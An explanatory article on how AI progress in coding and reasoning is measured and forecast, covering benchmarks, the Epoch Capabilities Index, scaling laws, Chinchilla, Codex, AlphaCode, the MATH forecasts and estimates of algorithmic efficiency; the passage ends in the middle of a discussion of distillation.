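# How fast AI has improved at coding and reasoning, and whether the trend will continue

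## How progress on coding and reasoning is measured

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token in a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more likely next time. To answer a question, the finished model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that were trained further after pretraining.

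In 2019, AI models failed simple programming exercises. By 2026, the best of them were finishing software tasks that take a skilled person days. It is hard to determine how fast this improvement happened and whether it will continue, because nobody can observe coding or reasoning ability directly. Researchers have test scores, and it is easy to make mistakes when using them to estimate a rate of improvement.

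### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Coding suits benchmarks well because a computer can check the answers. Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of numbers and a distance, and returns "true" if any two of the numbers are closer together than that distance. A script runs the model's program on inputs with known answers, so nobody needs to read the code. For the list 3, 9, 5 and the distance 3, the right output is "true", since 3 and 5 are two apart. A program that compares only neighbours in the list would return "false" and fail the task, even if it passed every other test.

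A simple reasoning task might be to work out how many minutes it takes to fill an empty 240-litre tank if a pump adds 15 litres a minute and a leak loses 3. The answer is 20, and a model that overlooks the leak will give 16. The script that grades the answer usually compares only the final number, so a model that reaches 20 by bad reasoning still gets full marks. GSM8K is a well-known benchmark of similar school word problems. OTIS Mock AIME is much harder, with practice problems for an American mathematics competition. FrontierMath is harder still, with problems that mathematicians wrote to challenge specialists.

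A model's score is normally the percentage of tasks it gets right. The useful range can be narrower than 0 to 100%. Guessing alone earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%, as Ho, Denain and colleagues point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Researchers often compare the score with a human baseline, which is the result people get on the same tasks. The baseline depends heavily on who takes the test and under what conditions. On the same physics exam, first-year students and professors will set very different baselines, and so will the same professors with and without a search engine.

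Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. Developers collect much of that data from the public web, where many benchmarks are also posted, sometimes with solutions. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer from a discussion page without working the problem out, and the scoring script will give it the same credit as a model that solved the problem. Test makers can reduce contamination by keeping problems private or by writing new ones after a model's training data ends. Neither measure prevents a milder version of the issue, in which a developer trains heavily on problems that resemble the test.

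Even a clean score depends on the model's settings. In data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 36% on OTIS Mock AIME when it answered straight away. It got 78% when it could use up to 32,000 tokens to work through a problem first.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in March 2023, leaving later models at most eight percentage points to gain. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single test lasts long enough to show a long trend.

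### Why percentages mislead about speed

Saturation is a visible sign of a more general problem: a percentage score describes only how one model did on one test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that aggregate scores depend on the benchmark as much as on the system, so they don't estimate what the system can do.

People who set exams met the difficulty long before AI researchers did. Students sit different papers, and 60% on a hard one may be a better result than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory, which came out of educational testing, deals with this by giving the student and the question separate numbers:

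P(correct) = logistic(a(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the test-taker's ability, D is the task's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply success depends on the gap between C and D. When C equals D, the chance of a right answer is one half. Each one-unit increase in a(C − D) multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. This raises a 50% chance of success to about 73%, but a 2% chance to only about 5%.

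Suppose a developer releases one model a year, each one unit more able than the last, and tests them all on a benchmark with difficulty 5 and slope 1.

| Year, and ability C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Gain in percentage points | – | 3 | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 | 3 |

The models improved by the same amount every year, but someone who followed only the score would see near-stagnation at first, a breakthrough around year five and a plateau by year nine. These apparent changes in pace reflect how difficult the test was relative to the models' ability at the time.

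### One scale for models that took different tests

Given enough scores, one can also use the formula to work backward to the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties, and so compare models that were never given the same test.

Suppose two tests both have slope 1. On the first, model A scores 27% and model B scores 73%. By the table above, A is one unit below that test's difficulty and B is one unit above it, so B is two units ahead of A. On the second test, B scores only 12%, while a newer model, C, scores 50%. B is therefore two units below the second test's difficulty and C is level with it. This places C two units ahead of B and four ahead of A, though A and C have no test in common. It also follows from B's scores that the second test is three units harder than the first, so nobody has to judge the difference by hand.

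The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this on a large scale and also estimates a slope for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, started from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible pairings had scores, but they overlapped enough to link the models and benchmarks. The method treats each benchmark as one big question, with a model's average score in place of the probability of a correct answer. The slope reflects how widely the tasks within the benchmark vary in difficulty. The fit does not use release dates or the amount of computation used in training, so the fairly steady rise in estimated ability over time is not built into the method.

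A few rows from Epoch AI's 2025 data show the principle at work. A dash marks a pairing with no score in that data.

| Model | Released | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 117 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
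| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 136 | – | 38% | 6% |
| GPT-5 mini (medium effort) | August 2025 | 142 | – | 78% | 19% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | August 2025 | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

Scores on OTIS Mock AIME rose 6 percentage points over the four index points between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They rose 31 percentage points over the next six index points, 40 over the six after that, and only 9 over the last eight. This matches the slow, fast, slow pattern of the invented example, but it is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the scores in the table helped to set the index values. As the dashes show, GPT-4 is the only model here with scores on both the easy test and the middle one, and without a few such models the tests could not be linked.

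Scores rise much faster on some benchmarks than on others because their slopes are steeper. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 more index points to go from a score of 20% to 80%. WeirdML, where models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets, has a slope of 0.08, and the same increase takes about 35 points. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, going from 20% to 80% takes about eleven months on ARC-AGI and about two and a half years on WeirdML.

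### What an ECI point means

The scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the gap C − D enters the formula. It has no natural unit either, since doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. The zero and the unit therefore have to be chosen. In the original paper, GPT-5 came out at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to those two. A model at 160 is ahead of GPT-5 by half the distance that separates GPT-5 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is not "7% more capable", because percentages depend on where the zero is set.

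Both of the scale's anchors are AI models, and the fit uses only AI models' scores, so no value on the scale corresponds to a typical adult, an expert, or "human-level AI", a term that forecasters define in different ways.

The index is meant for comparing differences in scores. Epoch AI writes that, in theory, a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and slope. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. That would be unlikely to change the order of the models much, but the possibility is a reason to be wary of claims that rest on one jump being slightly larger than another.

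Small gaps between models mean little. In Epoch AI's table for the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, but the 90% interval around each score is about six points wide. Scores can also move when new data come in, even if the model hasn't changed. GPT-4's score rose from 125.7 to 126.2 between two editions of the data.

Summarizing a model's ability in a single number is a bigger simplification. Falcon-180B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B have almost the same overall score in the 2025 data, at 114.0 and 113.6, yet Falcon scored 54% on GSM8K and Qwen scored 84%. The Qwen model may be better at arithmetic than its overall score suggests, or its developers may have trained it on problems close to the test, but we can't tell which from these two scores. Ho and colleagues found similar differences between developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall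 ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which relies on images. Overall, the predictions are reasonably accurate. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted curves account for 71% of the variation on average.

Epoch AI publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics, but warns in *Domain-specific ECI* that they cannot show long-term trends within those fields. This leaves a gap in the history of coding progress. The general index is the best long series available, but it is subject to any flaws in its underlying benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index will overestimate models if their developers tune them to popular tests.

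### Doubling times and logarithmic axes

The ECI of the best models has risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, while other measures of the same models curve steeply upwards. Both can be right because adding a fixed number of points to ECI can correspond to multiplying another measure by a fixed factor.

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially if it is multiplied by the same factor in every period. The usual way to state exponential growth is the doubling time. If something grows sevenfold in twelve months, then:

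doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln 7 = 12 × 0.693 / 1.946 ≈ 4.3 months

If that rate continues, the sevenfold gain becomes 49-fold after two years and 343-fold after three. On an ordinary chart, the first of those three years looks flat. A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal factors, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears on it as a straight line, and the line's slope gives the doubling time.

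METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model is estimated to complete half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation, which fits a logistic curve using the logarithm of the human's working time as the measure of difficulty. When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it noted that 5 index points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. A gain of 14 points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings, or about a sevenfold increase in the time horizon each year.

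The same models over the same months can therefore appear as a straight line on one chart and a sharply accelerating curve on the other. It makes more sense to ask whether the pace has changed on a given measure, and whether other measures show the same thing, than to choose between the charts by eye. People on both sides of the argument about AI progress tend to choose by eye, which doesn't settle the question.

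A steady doubling time in the past does not guarantee the next doubling. Ho and colleagues extended their own trend three years ahead but called the result naive because it did not account for what causes the trend. Progress might slow if growth in the computing power used for training slows, or it might speed up if AI systems take over part of AI research. In their data, extending the line from the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because OpenAI released the first models trained to reason that month.

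## 2019 to 2022: larger models and the first missed forecasts

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion, and by early 2022 the largest model of the same general design had 530 billion. Developers justified this growth with measurements, not a new theory of intelligence. The measurements showed that larger models predict text better, by amounts developers could estimate before paying for the training.

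### The scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 25%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero. A model's overall loss is the average over many tokens.

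The loss fell along a power law, which means that multiplying the model's size by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for training compute, with an exponent of 0.050. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The gains were small but predictable. The trends held across more than six orders of magnitude, and details such as the number of layers in the model had little effect. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curves to flatten at some point,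 since the loss cannot reach zero.

Training compute itself is easy to estimate. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4N. For D tokens of training text, the total is:

C = 6ND

A developer with a fixed amount of compute C therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times larger and the text only 1.8 times longer. This advice led to very large models such as GPT-3, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Developers trained most large models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size.

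### Chinchilla

The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the loss with a formula that includes both size and text:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text can't be predicted with certainty. The second and third terms are the penalties for having limited parameters and limited training text. On a fixed compute budget, doubling N means halving D, so one penalty shrinks while the other grows. The best split minimizes their sum. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it with three methods and found each time that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2 times.

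Much of the disagreement came from how Kaplan and colleagues measured loss. Developers make large adjustments to a model early in training and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed schedule for every run and recorded the loss at points along the way, when the adjustments were still large. The loss at those points was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there, which distorted the estimated value of training text. Most of their models were also much smaller than the ones in the later study.

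DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the best model for the same budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they trained one to check. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. By the formula for compute:

Gopher: 6 × (280 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 5.0 × 10^23 operations

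Chinchilla: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 operations

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gives Gopher's training compute as 5.76 × 10^23 operations, nearly the same as Chinchilla's. A machine doing 10^15 operations a second would need more than 18 years to train either model.

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It also cost less to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size. The improvement came from using the same compute more efficiently, and such algorithmic efficiency became a steady source of progress alongside larger budgets. Although Hoffmann and colleagues could compare only two large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, developers could no longer treat parameter count as a measure of progress.

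### A predictable loss and an unpredictable skill

The scaling laws predict loss, but people want programs that run and answers that are correct. Loss is only loosely connected to these because it is an average over every token, and most tokens in a program are routine. If a model writes "less than" where the program needs "less than or equal to", that one wrong token barely affects the average, but the program fails.

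Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and did better on average, but some of the tasks on which it did worse tested reasoning. It scored lower on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also scored lower on four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another large collection, including mathematical induction and logical arguments.

DeepMind researchers saw a starker case while training a model to write code. After about 50,000 training steps, its loss on unseen solutions began to rise, which usually means further training is making the model worse. But the share of problems it could solve kept increasing. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that the model was assigning less probability to unusual solutions and more to typical ones. That makes it worse at predicting the full range of solutions programmers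 wrote, but it needs only one working solution to solve a problem.

### The first coding results

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark that measures coding directly. It has 164 short problems, each with a description of a Python function and a set of tests (7.7 on average). The team wrote the problems by hand because the public code that models train on already contained many solutions to existing problems.

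Their model, Codex, was a GPT model with 12 billion parameters, trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code. It solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt. A GPT model of the same size without that further training solved none. The type of training text could evidently make up for a large difference in size, since Codex models with 300 million parameters did about as well as GPT-J, a general model 20 times larger whose training data included some code.

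The first-attempt score is called pass@1. Chen and colleagues also reported pass@100, the share of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passes the tests. Taking exactly 100 attempts would give a noisy estimate, so they generated n = 200 per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k would contain a success:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k from the n − c failures) / (ways to choose k from all n)

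They then averaged this over all the problems. If 4 of the 200 attempts at a problem pass, pass@1 is 4/200, or 2%. A random selection of 100 of those attempts has about a 6% chance of missing all four, so pass@100 is about 94%.

Codex solved 72.3% of the problems in at least one of 100 attempts according to the paper's main table, and 70.2% according to its abstract. Either way, it could solve far more problems than its first attempts suggested, but someone had to identify the correct programs. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% at the first attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% if the tests were used to choose among them, but only 44.5% if the choice was the attempt to which the model assigned the highest probability.

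Chen and colleagues expected a strong student finishing an introductory programming course to solve more of the problems than Codex did. They also built artificial tasks by chaining simple instructions, such as "convert the string to lowercase" followed by "remove every third character". Each extra instruction cut the pass rate by a factor of two or three, whereas a person who can follow two such instructions can usually follow five.

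### AlphaCode against human competitors

Programming competitions are much harder than HumanEval. Contestants get a long description of a puzzle, have to invent an efficient method, and then submit a program to hidden tests. Earlier models had solved only around 1 to 5% of such problems. DeepMind's AlphaCode, the system that Li and colleagues built, made heavy use of repeated attempts:

1. It generated up to a million programs for each problem.
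2. It ran them on the example inputs in the problem description and discarded those that failed, usually about 99%.
3. It ran the remaining programs on new inputs and grouped together those that gave the same outputs.
4. It submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to a limit of ten.

The grouping works because wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways, while correct ones behave alike.

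Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on ten programming contests held on the website Codeforces in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average, 54.3% of the participants did better than AlphaCode. Its participation was simulated, and that average could have been anywhere from 48% to 77% depending on the time penalties. Li and colleagues estimated that AlphaCode's rating was within the top 28% of people who had competed in the previous six months. As far as they knew, no computer system had been competitive with human entrants in programming contests before.

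Each further gain from this method took ten times as many attempts. On problems held back from training, a version of AlphaCode solved 16.4% with a thousand programs per problem, 25.4% with ten thousand and 29.6% with a hundred thousand. Larger models improved more with extra attempts, so using a better model was one way to limit how many were needed.

### Reasoning in steps

Language models were weak at arithmetic word problems in these years, partly because of how people asked the questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few examples with worked-out intermediate steps before the question. The model then wrote out its own steps before answering.

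The leaking tank in the earlier example needs 240 litres to fill, with 15 a minute coming in and 3 going out. A model that answers immediately has to produce "20" in a single prediction. If it first writes "15 − 3 = 12", it can use the 12 and only has to divide. Writing more tokens also gives the model more computation, because each token takes a roughly fixed amount.

Wei and colleagues reported that including worked examples in the prompt improved the performance of three large models on arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic tasks. With only eight such examples and no retraining, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM set a new record on the school word problems of GSM8K. It beat a version of GPT-3 that had been trained specifically for the task and used a second model to check its answers. PaLM already had the ability, but earlier tests had not revealed it, so a benchmark score is not necessarily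 the limit of what a model can do.

### Did abilities appear suddenly?

Chain-of-thought prompting helped models that were sufficiently large. Later in 2022, Wei and different co-authors argued that this was part of a wider pattern of "emergent" abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. If they were right, nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models, and the next increase in size might bring unexpected abilities.

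Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric produces the jumps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model has the same chance of getting each step right, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each step right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
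|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct final answer | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

When a model improves steadily at individual steps, its score on final answers stays near zero until it gets about 70% of the steps right, and then rises rapidly. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% will usually solve none of 164 problems.

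The Codex results fit this reply well. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem, which let them measure low success rates, and they found no jump as the models grew. First-attempt scores were 2% at 12 million parameters, 8% at 85 million, 16% at 679 million and 29% at 12 billion. The steep fall in the pass rate as they chained more instructions also fits the pattern in the table.

Even so, the strict score is often the one that matters to the user, because a program with nine correct steps out of ten still fails. Smooth underlying progress helps forecasters only if someone has measured it in smaller models and knows how it translates into finished tasks. In 2021, nobody had this information for most abilities.

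### The MATH forecast

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced a dataset of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, graded only on the final answer. The best model that year scored 6.9%, and at least one researcher told the dataset's creators that it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

That summer Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher whose group had released MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best score each June from 2022 to 2025. About 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Their combined forecast was 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress.

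On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast came due, Google published a score of 50.3% for Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific and mathematical text. The results in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) show where the gain came from.

| Model | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% |
| Minerva, 8 billion parameters | 14.1% |
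| Minerva, 540 billion parameters | 33.6% |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters, with majority voting | 50.3% |

Majority voting means generating many solutions, 64 in this case, and giving the most common final answer. It relies on wrong answers being more scattered than right ones, as AlphaCode's grouping does. Unlike pass@100, it does not require knowing the correct answer.

Size was only part of the explanation. Much of the improvement came from better training text and voting, applied to a very large model that Google had already built. The smallest Minerva beat a PaLM model more than 60 times larger and would have beaten the forecast on its own. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* adds that the largest Minerva scored only about 7 points higher than a version with 62 billion parameters. The forecasters had seen scores from a couple of older models, which had used neither chain-of-thought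 prompting nor voting.

MATH and HumanEval have both saturated since then, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a May 2026 newsletter titled "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks".

### What the miss can and cannot show

The forecasters were overconfident as well as wrong. They had given ranges that they were 90% sure of, and the MATH result was far outside theirs. MATH was one of four benchmarks in the contest:

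| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MMLU result was outside the 90% range too. Chinchilla had already passed the forecast for June 2023, which was 63.4%.

Steinhardt (2022) acknowledged in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress on MATH was much faster than predicted. Low pay and a clumsy website seem unlikely to explain the error. The average payout was about $80 per person for each benchmark, spread over four years of questions, and the website limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group he chose for its good record. Samotsvety had no such limit on its ranges,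 and it gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50% by 2026.

The exact size of the miss was partly due to luck. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would probably have been slightly too high, but the following year's forecast of 21% would then have been too low. In 2022, the models reached roughly the level that the forecasters had expected for 2025.

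The misses on MATH and MMLU are weak evidence that people underestimate AI progress in general. They are not independent tests of the forecasters, since the same kind of large language model drove both results. The video forecast was nearly right, and progress on the altered images was slower than expected. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an earlier review of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found a weak and inconclusive bias toward expecting more progress than occurred. The misses are even weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, a much vaguer event that may be decades away.

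Steinhardt and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress, he recalled in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The miss prompted him to start making his own forecasts, and in July 2022 he registered predictions for MATH and MMLU, to be scored a year later alongside everyone else's.

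## 2023 to mid-2024: GPT-4 and the case that progress was slowing

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, eight months after Steinhardt registered his forecasts. It did much better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on most tests of coding, mathematics and professional knowledge. For about a year after that, no model was clearly better than GPT-4, and some observers concluded that the approach behind the gains was reaching its limits.

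### GPT-4's scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the two models on standard benchmarks and on exams written for people.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LeetCode coding problems, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| LeetCode coding problems, medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| LeetCode coding problems, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
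| GSM8K (school word problems) | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| Uniform Bar Exam (for American lawyers) | 213 of 400 | 298 of 400 |

The gains in coding were mostly on easier problems. GPT-4's rating on Codeforces was in the bottom 5% of competitors, although AlphaCode, which made many attempts at each problem, had finished near the middle of the field more than a year earlier.

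GPT-4's bar exam result got the most attention. In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz reported in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* that GPT-3.5 got 50.3% on the multiple-choice part, where guessing gives 25%, and they expected a language model to pass that part soon. GPT-4 passed the whole exam three months later. OpenAI put its score at about the 90th percentile, which was probably too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarizes a critique by Martínez, who pointed out that the comparison group was people sitting the exam in February. Many of them were retaking it after failing in July, and they score well below the usual candidates. The graders also didn't use the standard marking scheme for the essays.

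A less famous result matters more for forecasting. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its HumanEval performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The prediction assumed that, for a group of problems, the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power law in training compute C:

average of −log(pass rate) = α / C^k

Here α and k are positive constants. A pass rate of 10% on every problem in the group gives −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. Enough extra compute to halve that number raises the pass rate to 32%, and halving the number again raises the rate to 56%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

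So a developer with a series of smaller models could predict a larger model's coding score, which outside forecasters had been unable to do. But the method only works on problems that the smaller models sometimes solve, so it can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that all its predecessors fail.

### A year without a clear successor

Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities of the models that followed in their 2025 paper. The scores below use the paper's original units, in which the best models gained an average of 0.55 a year.

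| Model | Released | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 1.40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 1.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 1.97 |

A year after GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus led it by 0.07, which is about an eighth of a normal year's progress and too small a gap to be sure of. By June 2024 the lead over GPT-4 was 0.21, compared with the 0.69 expected from fifteen months at the average pace.

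Developers had strong commercial reasons to beat GPT-4, so it was reasonable to suspect that they couldn't. Press reports in late 2024 described diminishing returns from pretraining. The limited stock of text to train on was another reason to expect a slowdown.

Progress did slow in the year after GPT-4's release, but that did not predict the following year's pace. The slowdown occurred partly because GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it came out. Claude 2 was still 0.20 behind it four months later, so other developers spent much of the year catching up. The best models' scores began rising faster around April 2024, months before the press reports appeared.

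The narrower claim about pretraining has held up better. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that it had not trained to reason at length. Its estimated ability was 2.09, a gain of 0.49 over GPT-4 in two years, or about half the average pace. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller model trained to reason, had already scored 2.16. Pretraining was still improving models, but not fast enough to sustain the trend by itself.

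The pause among the most capable models also hid progress in smaller ones. Within 16 months of GPT-4's release, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, had matched the original GPT-4. To account for this progress, we need to measure how efficiently developers use their compute as well as how much they have.

### Effective compute

Suppose a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computation. A developer who uses it on a budget of 10^25 operations gets a model as good as the old method would have produced with 2 × 10^25. Researchers call the second number the effective compute:

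effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about 5x a year. Efficiency is harder to measure because nobody publishes it. The basic method is to pick a level of performance and find how much compute developers needed to reach it at different dates. If one model needed 8 × 10^23 operations in 2022 and another needed 2 × 10^23 in 2024, efficiency rose fourfold in two years, or 2x a year.

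Two models rarely perform exactly alike, so researchers usually fit a curve through many of them. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023 and compared their losses on standard collections of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters N and the amount of text D with effective quantities that grow over time:

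N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which developers learned to make better use of parameters and text. Since training compute is about 6ND, efficiency grows at the combined rate a + b. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x.

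In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues used estimated ability across many benchmarks instead of loss:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this formula, k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the training method. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because Meta had trained the models within each family in the same way with different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of:

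e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 per year

The uncertainty range is 1x to 50x. Each family had only four models, and the estimate depends heavily on which family is used. It is 4x a year with the Llama 2 models and 20x with the Llama 3.1 models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the three estimates. It comes from Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and found the least compute any of them had used to reach each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks. He then measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across the score levels was 16x a year, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was about 60x.

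### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss after pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | About 3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ability of the best models across many benchmarks | About 6x (1x to 50x) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest model to reach a given score, 2023 to 2025 | 16x to 60x |

The 2024 estimate leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, such as training a model to reason, while the other two include some of it.

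Scher's figure also describes catching up with existing models, which is easier than being first. Developers can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The small model then looks very efficient because its compute count leaves out what was used to train the larger one. In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues exclude models known to be distilled because they reveal little about how quickly the best models can improve.

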